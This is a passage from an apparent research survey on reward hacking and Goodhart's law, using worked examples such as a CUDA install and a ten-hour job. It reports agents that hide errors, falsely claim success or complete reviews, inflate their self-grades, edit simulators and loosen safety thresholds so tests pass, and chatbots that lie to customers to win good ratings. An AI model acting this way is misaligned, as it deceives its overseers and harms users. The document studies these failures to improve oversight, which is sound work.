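Below 30% trust, the evaluator trains the agent to produce the long log, and the user loses half a point per run to unwanted output. Above 30%, it trains the agent to stop without installing NumPy and still get credit for installing it. Installing quietly is the best choice, but it never earns the highest reward at any level of trust, because its successes look exactly like stopping and its failures are visible. At 90% trust, stopping is favoured both because the evaluator overestimates it by 4.5 points and because the evaluator would slightly underestimate quiet installation.

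Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds in simulation. A program acting as the evaluator made choices using the assumed formula, and an algorithm learned a reward function from those choices and computed the best policy for it. As they varied $r$ and the evaluator's belief, the learned behaviour in the CUDA example changed exactly at the derived thresholds. In the NumPy example, it matched the derivation in all but four settings. The simulated worlds have only a handful of states and no language model, so the result confirms the derivation but doesn't show how often real training leads to this outcome.

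The problem also doesn't come only from assuming a particular kind of evaluator, since in some cases training won't select the best action whichever look the evaluator favours. In another example, the best action usually produces a result that looks identical to the second-best action's result, but occasionally produces one that looks different. The second-best action always produces the shared look, so training selects it if the evaluator favours that look. If the evaluator favours the other look, training selects a third action, which produces that look more often than the best action does.

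### Telling the learner what the evaluator couldn't see

The learning algorithm is partly at fault because it assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore propose giving it information about what the evaluator saw and believed. The algorithm can then treat a preference for a quiet log as evidence about all the runs the evaluator thought could have produced that log, weighted by how likely the evaluator thought each run was.

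They tried this in four settings of the two examples where standard RLHF had failed, and it found the truly best policy in three. In the fourth, CUDA with an even chance of success and 50% suspicion, the agent still suppressed the errors. The theory explains the two successes in the NumPy settings, but it doesn't guarantee the third, CUDA with a 10% chance of success, which the authors attribute to luck.

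A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, its feedback can show only that they are worth 10 points on average. Both might be worth 10, or success without suppression might be worth −80 and success with suppression 100. The evaluator would make the same choice in every possible comparison under either set of values, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. An agent trained on the second set would suppress its errors every time.

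Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*. It is the set of changes to the return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every log. (In linear algebra notation, it is $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$, where $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of beliefs and $\Gamma$ adds up a run's rewards.) The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because logs with only one explanation are enough to work out the value of stopping after Python, and the value of the quiet success then follows from the average.

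When there is ambiguity, modelling the evaluator's belief can do more harm than the fault it is meant to correct. Suppose two actions look alike and are equally good, and a third is visibly better. Standard RLHF correctly chooses the third. A learner that models the evaluator's belief can infer only the average value of the first two, so it may assign one of them a very high value and choose it instead.

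The remedy also needs someone to write down the evaluator's belief. If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the belief cause only small mistakes in the result. But no evaluator holds probabilities for every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling beliefs about features instead, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses the only security hole among them. The feedback therefore contains no information about security holes and is compatible with a return function that rewards them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a hole that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one. So the evaluator can miss some faults but must sometimes catch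 each kind, and the learner must know which ones the evaluator misses.

Lang and Forré propose that large pre-trained models could supply both the features and an imitation of the evaluator's blind spots, perhaps by prompting a model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version. They have not tested this. Their advice is easier to follow when the evaluator lacks information that no amount of intelligence could recover from the log. In that case, they recommend showing the reward function only what the evaluator saw while it is learning from the evaluator's choices.

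The remedy doesn't solve the subscription company's problem. It uses feedback on incomplete logs to infer what the evaluator wants, then applies the answer to the complete run. This requires the learner to see the complete run. The manager already knows that customers should stay, but doesn't know whether they did. Neither does the learner, because the company has to give its feedback before the consequences are known.

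### An evaluator who catches on

The model makes the strong assumption that the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. In the first CUDA case, the trained agent suppresses its errors on every run, so every run with a quiet log has a hidden failure, yet the evaluator still puts the probability of one at 50%. An evaluator who checked a few machines would soon put it near 100%, well above the threshold, and further training would then favour the open attempt.

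Lang and colleagues consider an extreme case, which they call unrealistic, in which the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly about how the world works. The average score then equals the average true return, and the incentive to mislead disappears. Such an evaluator wouldn't need the log, since it could calculate how well the policy does.

Real evaluators are somewhere in between, and they don't always learn how much to trust quiet logs. Suppose the NumPy evaluator starts with 90% trust in them. The agent learns to skip installing NumPy, the evaluator finds out and stops trusting quiet logs, and the agent switches to verbose output. The evaluator then sees no more quiet logs, so it has no chance to regain its trust in them, and the user still has to deal with long logs. The ideal evaluator would avoid this because it would know when an agent installs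 quietly and would trust that agent's logs accordingly.

Catching on also requires finding out what happened. Looking at the machine shows whether CUDA is installed, but the subscription manager gets only one correction every six months.

### When the agent writes the log

The other strong assumption is that observations depend only on the state of the world. Under this assumption, the agent can affect the log through its actions, for instance by running a command with its errors suppressed, but it cannot simply write a line that says CUDA is installed. Lang and colleagues mention the alternative but leave it out of their analysis. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't. The company's message count and dashboard fit the assumption reasonably well, because the email system and the database produce them, but the one-page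 summary doesn't fit it at all.

If the agent in the CUDA example reports the result of the installation in its own words, and the rewards stay the same with $r = 1$, an admission of failure scores −4 because the evaluator believes it. The evaluator believes a claim of success with probability $c$. A true claim is worth 11 and a false one −5, like any hidden failure, so a claim of success scores $16c - 5$ whether or not it is true.

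If $c$ is above one sixteenth, an agent that has failed scores higher by claiming success. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to doubt roughly 94% of such claims, compared with 83% for quiet logs. If $c$ is below one sixteenth, an agent that has succeeded scores lower for reporting success than for reporting failure. The agent gains nothing by actually installing CUDA at any level of trust, because the score depends only on the sentence and the agent can write either sentence at any time. In the original example, a sufficiently suspicious evaluator could at least make the open attempt score higher when it was worth making, because the installer, rather than the agent, wrote the line that reported success.

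Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a more general version for an extreme case. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. They assume that a manipulating action is always available and always produces the maximum observed reward of 1, while the average reward for honest work is capped at some amount below 1. The best policy is then to manipulate at every step, however much weight the agent gives to future rewards. This result is unsurprising because the assumption makes the evaluator completely credulous, but the CUDA calculation suggests that a slightly credulous evaluator is often enough to make manipulation the better policy.

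They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. In one condition the model's grade was its reward, and in another the model still graded itself but its reward came from an independent measure of accuracy. When Llama's own grade was its reward for writing one-sentence summaries of news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an independent reward and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20.

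The models were overconfident even without the incentive, which made it worse. On summaries, their self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on the reward, and by about 0.92 when the grades set it. The excess was only about 0.20, even with the incentive, when the models judged whether a film review was positive or negative, where the answer is clear. In simple arithmetic, Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades, so an agent can learn both to do the work and to overrate it.

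An agent that influences what people see doesn't always work against them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses an assistant that works for a person whose preferences it may not fully know, and finds that interfering with the person's observations can be the best way to pass on something only the assistant knows, although other useful information is lost. For example, a summary might leave out 2,900 routine messages to draw attention to a hundred angry replies. An evaluator who sees only the summary can't distinguish this omission from one that makes the agent look good.

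Evidence from current agents is consistent with this explanation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review every file in a folder and report how they had done it. The folders were small enough for each model to read in full, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent didn't open every file. In about four fifths of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. A user who reads only the report can't tell these runs from complete ones, yet agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The study tested finished models, not their training, so it can't show that evaluators had rewarded such reports.

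The models also misled their users in different ways. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review 36 times and never left a gap unmentioned without making such a claim, while Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims but left gaps unmentioned 54 times. An evaluator who penalised only false statements would prefer Grok's reports, although Opus disclosed 41% of its incomplete reviews and Grok only 24%. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, which is a problem for any scheme that rewards agents for honest reports.

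An evaluator can catch a false claim only if it has some other way to distinguish it from a true one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a result of this kind for agents' claims about their own abilities. A tester who can tell two things apart can expose an agent that falsely claims to do the same. But no test of behaviour can prove that an agent is hiding this ability, because the agent can act exactly like one that lacks it.

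## When does improving a proxy make the outcome worse?

Suppose an agent has ten hours for a job. It spends $w$ hours on the work and $r$ hours on the report. Only the work helps the principal, so the outcome is $V = w$. The evaluator studies the report, looks briefly at the work, and arrives at this score:

$$M = 2\sqrt{w} + 4\sqrt{r}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either activity raises the score by less than the hour before. If the agent splits its time evenly, the score is 13.4 and the outcome is 5. The agent can raise the score by moving time to the report until an extra hour would add the same amount to either term, which happens when $r = 4w$, at two hours of work and eight of reporting. The score is then 14.1 and the outcome is 2, so raising the proxy by 5% has reduced the outcome by 60%.

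Past records might give the evaluator good reason to trust this score. Suppose all the earlier agents split their time evenly and differed only in how many hours they worked. Their scores follow $M = 6\sqrt{V}$, so a higher score always means more work done. The first three rows of the table show such agents, and the last three keep the hours at ten and change the split.

| Total hours | Work (the outcome) | Report | Score |
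|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 14.1 |

The rows could also describe one agent at successive stages of training. It first learns to waste less time, and then learns that reporting raises its score more than working does. Its score rises at every stage, while the outcome rises from 2 to 5 and then falls back to 2.

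### Four ways for a good proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a proxy and a goal can break. The ten-hour job can illustrate all four.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose the agents all split their time evenly, but the evaluator's mood adds a random error to each score. The top scorer out of a hundred is probably both good and lucky. If quality and luck vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, an agent that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better than average. Any inexact measure has this problem. The top scorer may disappoint, but it is still a better choice than an agent picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. But applying the rule requires knowing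 how noisy the scores are, and that takes some true outcomes to compare them with.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship to the outcome no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. In the ten-hour job, no agent that splits its time evenly can score above 13.4. If the evaluator searches a large pool for an agent that scores 14.1, only one with unusual habits will qualify. The formula from the old records predicts an outcome of 5.6 for that agent, but the real outcome is 2.

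*Causal* failure happens when someone tries to improve an outcome by raising a proxy that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. In the old records, agents with long reports had done more work, because both grew with the total hours. A manager who concludes that reporting makes agents productive, and orders eight hours of reporting, will raise the scores and cut the work from five hours to two. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe the same mistake with language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't make it more informative.

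*Adversarial* failure involves another party with its own goals. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this effect, the principal rewards the agent for the measure, and the agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that had always been constant. The ten-hour job fits this model well. The even split was constant in the old records, so the evaluator had no reason to think about it until the agent changed it.

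The mechanisms often occur together, but a remedy for one may have no effect on another. If the manager averages the scores of three evaluators, the result will be less noisy, but all three will still weight the report twice as heavily as the work.

### What would a safe proxy have to be like?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy can't mislead, however hard an agent optimizes it. They call a proxy *unhackable* if there is no pair of policies in which one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Ties are allowed. The score in the ten-hour job fails this test because the even split and the two-and-eight split are such a pair.

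The main example in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a choice of rooms that the owner likes less. The owner can also ignore some differences in value between rooms. Equal rewards are unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the robot would then choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen, worth 3.

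This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. In the example of the owner who forgot the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the kitchen every day is worth 1 point a day to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy. A second robot rolls a die each morning, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. On average, it scores higher on the proxy, at a third of a point a day, but is worth only half a point a day to the owner.

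Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the set of policies includes every possible mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum whose weights depend on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Small changes in these weights produce policies in every direction, and two different weighted sums will rank some of them differently. The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that already score well or to those that are almost deterministic. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it without knowing the true reward.

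The definition is too strict to be a practical test, as Skalse and colleagues suggest, because it counts every misranked pair, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, a reward for washing dishes ranks clean dishes above solving climate change, but this error doesn't matter because training a dishwashing agent would never lead it to solve climate change. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

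In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose defining reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A proxy qualifies if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict, and uses it to prove that reward functions repaired by its method are not hackable. By this standard, whether the faulty score makes the outcome of the ten-hour job worse depends on how the agent worked before. If it used to split its time evenly, the outcome has fallen from 5 to 2, but if it used to spend nine hours on the report, the outcome has risen from 1 to 2.

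### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out?

The score in the ten-hour job partly reflects the work, but in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse proxies that ignore part of what matters entirely. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The proxy rises whenever one of its features rises, and raising any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources.

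"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles on the state with the highest proxy score, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly without changing the score and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the original state could not have had the highest one.

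If the evaluator in the ten-hour job looked only at the report, the agent would do no work. It works for two hours only because the evaluator also looks briefly at the work. If the work has weight $a$ and the report has weight $b$, the agent scores highest by spending $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of its time on work. That is a fifth of the time with weights of 2 and 4, half with equal weights, and nine tenths if the work counts three times as much as the report. Even a partial measurement of the outcome can therefore greatly change how the agent divides its time, but the subscription company has no such measurement to add on the night of the run.

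The theorem requires that more of a measured feature always raises the proxy. This fails if no report can get any better after three hours. The agent then has seven hours left over, which it can spend working without lowering its proxy score. The proxy still doesn't reward that work, but it no longer discourages it. The theorem also doesn't indicate how long optimisation takes to reach the end state it describes.

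### When maximising a proxy does no harm

A feature can fall to its minimum without the world getting worse overall. Sven Neth makes this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization* with an example. Suppose value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Someone who can't measure beauty maximises happiness alone and ends up with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, a total of about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if both features started at 3, but a rise from 4 if both started at 2.

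Sometimes maximising a proxy gives the best result. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are non-negative features, the limit is $x + y \le 5$, and the true value is $x + 2y$. The best state is then $x = 0$ and $y = 5$. A proxy that counts only $y$ leads to the same state, because a unit of $x$ uses as much of the limit as a unit of $y$ but adds half the value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, compactness, under which true utility must eventually fall. Neth objects that it guarantees a fall only if some omitted feature can drop low enough. In the happiness example, beauty stops at zero before the damage outweighs the gain from (2, 2). Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true utility with a lower bound, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

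Neth therefore suggests two conditions of a different kind. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach that state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Neth finds this plausible for most things people care about, because the present world usually contains some of everything that matters.

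I find the second condition more useful for judging an agent, because the alternative to running it is usually leaving things as they are.

Neth's measures of loss quantify both comparisons for the ten-hour job. The *actual loss* is the outcome before optimisation minus the outcome after it, which is 5 − 2 = 3 hours of work. The *ideal loss* is the best possible outcome minus the outcome after optimisation, which is 10 − 2 = 8 hours. Measuring the work properly would be worthwhile if it cost less than the value of eight hours of work, as a phone call to the gym easily would.

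### Some errors in the reward help training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some disagreements between proxy and outcome are harmless during training and that others speed it up. The paper studies *policy gradient*, the usual method of reinforcement learning for language models. In its simplest form, policy gradient raises an answer's probability by an amount that depends on how far the answer's reward exceeds the current average and how probable the answer already is.

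A mediocre answer that the model gives often can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that it gives rarely. Once the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, training almost stops because the average reward is close to that answer's reward. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. With these correct rewards, the model stayed on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers incorrectly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the model went straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

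They found a similar effect in a real but small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each answer had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit (half the reward for each constraint) could teach the model only the easy one, while an all-or-nothing reward for fully correct answers could teach it both. In some of their other experiments, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so this result isn't a general argument against partial credit.

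Proxy errors about answers that the model almost never gives have little effect, but this is guaranteed only if those answers were rare enough at the start, and the required rarity grows exponentially with the length of training. The proofs also assume a simplified model, a single prompt and exact gradients. A designer who wants to mark down mediocre answers on purpose has to know which ones they are, and nobody can tell helpful errors from harmful ones without the outcome.

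### Does optimising less limit the damage?

In the table, the outcome improves for a while before it gets worse, so an agent that stopped at the right moment would do well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this pattern widely known. They optimised language models against a learned proxy and tracked a separate "gold" score that stood in for the true reward. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The fall can also be sudden, as in experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues where the true reward collapsed after improving for a long time.

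The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in outcomes to gaps in the evaluator's training data. Strong optimisation leads a model to produce unusual outputs. The evaluator was trained on few examples of these, so its scores for them are unreliable.

The 2022 curves are a poor guide to current agents. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the pattern might break down once models could. In Thaman's more recent tests, o3 copied answers from an index meant for the grader. The curve also doesn't appear in every experiment. Stronger selection increased reward hacking in only one of the two best-of-N experiments described earlier, the one with robot movements.

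The simplest way to use the curve is *early stopping*, ending the optimisation before the outcome starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) suggested it for reinforcement learning. In the ten-hour job, stopping early would lower the score very little. More than half of the total gain in score from changing the split comes from the first hour that the agent takes away from the work. The third hour adds less than 1% to the score and reduces the outcome from 3 to 2.

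Neth discusses a version called "chill optimization", in which the principal maximises the best available proxy, stops as soon as the outcome starts getting worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The principal only needs to know whether the outcome is going up or down, not its exact value. Neth admits that even this may be hard to know, because the effects can be delayed and other events can cause a decline. The subscription company has both problems, since it won't see any change for six months, and by then a competitor may have cut its prices.

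### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers also limit optimisation with a penalty. Wang and colleagues describe the standard form in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the training objective is the proxy reward minus a multiple of the *KL divergence*. This divergence measures how far the model's choices have moved from those of a trusted earlier version.

Suppose the trusted version makes a choice once in a million times and the new version makes it every time. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, so with a multiple of 1 the penalty for the switch is 13.8 points. Whether that prevents the switch depends on how much the proxy can overrate a rare choice. If the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, only one choice in a million is overrated by more than about 4.8 points, and an error of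 that size is too small to make the switch worth the penalty.

Other distributions have *heavy tails*, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, unlike adult height. If the errors have a heavy tail, the one-in-a-million choice might be overrated by 1,000 points, and the model gains far more reward than it loses to the penalty by switching to that choice completely. A penalty a hundred times larger would stop that switch. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of a choice's rarity, so if the tail is heavy enough, some even rarer choice will have an error large enough to outweigh even the larger penalty. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) cites *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose subtitle states that regularising with KL divergence "does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification".

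Capping the score would help with this problem. If scores run from 0 to 10, no choice can gain the model more than 10 points, which is less than the penalty of 13.8. But the cap doesn't limit how much a highly rated choice can harm the outcome.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, even without a penalty, the tails of the distributions determine whether too much optimisation is merely useless for the true goal (the "weak" form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the "strong" form). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises later work that adds a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

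Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its errors can grow in many directions that the proxy doesn't cover. They want developers to limit optimisation, with a margin of safety. Their case for caution is reasonable, but their claim about the default is a guess about the tails of the error distribution, which nobody has measured. They point out that measuring them would require a mathematical description of what people want.

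### Is there always a safe amount of optimisation?

A seemingly reassuring theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent with a baseline, the best a policy could do with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but doing little damage.

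The paper first shows how badly a fixed proxy can work for a very capable agent. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both, but there are too many other ways to exploit the reward to list them all. Under the paper's conditions, a proxy that kept such an agent safe would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. The main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, since someone who objects to one kind of blackout will usually object to similar ones. A second version assumes that knowing the value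 of one outcome fully reveals the values of similar outcomes in the same group, but nothing about outcomes in other groups.

One reassuring result is called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the baseline, as long as some of the policies that looked equally good in advance can turn out better than others. Suppose ten ways of working look equally good and the designer can give only a faint hint about which are better. An agent that leans slightly towards the hint will do a little better on average than one that picks at random.

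The theorem is much weaker than a guarantee that every proxy is safe for a sufficiently limited agent, because it assumes the designer can choose the proxy. A bad proxy may do harm at every level of optimization pressure. For example, if an agent already splits its ten hours evenly, the first minute it moves to the report makes the outcome worse. The theorem also doesn't identify the right level of pressure, which depends on the true reward.

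### Finding the turning point

The evaluator can't work out where to set any of these limits by watching the proxy. In the table, the scores rise more and more slowly, from 8.5 to 12.0, 13.4, 13.8, 14.0 and 14.1. This slowdown isn't a reliable sign that the outcome is getting worse, because the square roots also slow the scores of agents that split their time evenly. An agent that split 11.1 hours evenly would also score 14.1, but its outcome would be 5.6 instead of 2. An evaluator who doesn't know how the agent spent its time can't tell the two cases apart.

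Stopping very early can also lead to a poor outcome. If the evaluator stops training at a score of 8.5, the outcome is 2, the same as with no limit.

Finding the peak requires true outcomes from runs on both sides of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had their gold score, and the robot experiment had a simulator. For a task with a missing outcome, a developer could find the peak on similar tasks that do have scores and stop at the same point, but the peak may be in a different place. If the evaluator in the ten-hour job gave equal weight to the work and the report, the even split would have the highest score, and the developer would have no reason to stop before reaching it. The developer would need true outcomes to know whether the two tasks have similar weights.

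An early measurement that predicts the late outcome might substitute for it, but that measurement is also a proxy and can fail in the same ways. To learn whether the agent should have stopped at 500 messages instead of sending 3,000, the subscription company's manager would have to try both limits on comparable groups of customers, then wait six months to count how many in each group had left.

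## What if the outcome arrives only after the run?

An evaluator who can't wait for an outcome has to predict it. At seven in the morning, the subscription company's manager can rate the night's work only by how many customers it seems likely to keep. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *foresight* feedback. *Hindsight* feedback would be a rating the manager gives six months later, after counting the customers who left.

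Foresight feedback rewards an agent for raising expectations, because the evaluator's prediction depends partly on what the agent has said. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 point to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a television 0. No set in the shop has 8K. If the shop's chatbot admits this, the shopper leaves and expects 0 points. If the chatbot claims that one does, and the shopper is 95% sure of this, the shopper expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points, buys the set and gives the chatbot a high rating. Training on these ratings favours the false claim. If shoppers instead gave their ratings after plugging in the television, the false claim would score −1, which is lower than the 0 for admitting the truth.

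The false claim also harms the shopper, who makes a bad purchase because of it. The flattering logs in the CUDA example didn't cause this kind of harm, because the installation had already failed by the time the evaluator read them.

### A shop with a chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers. In the main setting, each customer chose between three products of the same kind, such as televisions. The chatbot could read a table of each product's price and eight features, though the table sometimes left a feature unspecified. The customer had one absolute requirement and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Two other settings replaced the products with restaurants and online courses.

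The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small and now old. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. It compared conversations from two shops and picked the shop with the more satisfying service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these choices per setting for training. Under immediate feedback, the customer chose between the shops straight after the conversations. Under simulated hindsight, the customer first decided what to buy, then learned something about the outcome of the purchase, such as whether the product met the requirement, before choosing between the shops.

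*True utility* measured what the customers actually got. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when another suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77. Satisfaction was a rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward function learned from the customers' choices, the results were:

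| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell to an average of −0.71. Since no customer can score less than −1, at least 71% of them must have bought something without the feature they needed, which is worse than buying nothing. Simulated hindsight raised utility to 0.18, still far below the 1 point that a customer gets by buying the cheapest suitable product. The contrast was similar with direct preference optimisation (−0.51 under immediate feedback and 0.18 with simulated hindsight), and utility moved in the same directions in the restaurant and course settings.

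One conversation involved three televisions. Two had 8K and were priced at $1,860 and $1,438. The third was $1,010, but the table didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 television was the cheapest with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, each of whom had an imaginary purchase to make. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

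| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. First ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. So an immediate rating can be informative about an agent that hasn't trained on immediate ratings.

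Even the second rating missed some bad advice. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't mark down a chatbot that had wrongly told them no product was suitable.

### Does an inaccurate simulator still help?

The hindsight used in training was simulated because selling thousands of people the wrong television to train a chatbot would be expensive and unethical. Liang and colleagues argue that even inaccurate simulated outcomes help, as long as the errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. One way to keep the errors independent is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The last row of the first table supports the argument: Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model but still brought utility above zero.

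A simulator is itself a proxy. An agent can't raise its score with a glowing summary, because the simulator doesn't take the summary as input, but the agent can still choose actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose the subscription company's agent can either offer a discount, which would keep 50 customers, or fix a billing fault, which would keep 200. The simulator learned from old records, in which people who logged in tended to stay, so it predicts that the discount will keep 300 and the repair 200. Training therefore favours the discount, and the company keeps 150 fewer customers than it could have.

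I think the objection is right, and the shop experiments hardly test it because their outcomes were so easy to simulate. A television either had 8K or didn't when the customer asked, and the product table usually recorded which. The shop simulator only had to compare a purchase with a requirement, whereas the company's simulator would have to forecast what thousands of people will do over six months.

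The paper's mathematical result doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns only how far ahead the evaluator can see. Suppose each step after the conversation is worth between 0 and 1 point, and counts for 90% as much as the step before. An evaluator who sees ten steps ahead can then misjudge the difference between two agents by at most about 3.1 points, and one who sees fifty steps ahead by at most about 0.05. These bounds assume that the evaluator sees what really happens, so they don't limit the error when a simulator gets those steps wrong.

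Simulated hindsight therefore looks most useful when an agent mainly gives advice and the consequences of following it are easy to work out. It could stop the manager from rewarding confident summaries, but it can't supply the missing customer count.

### Early signs of a late outcome

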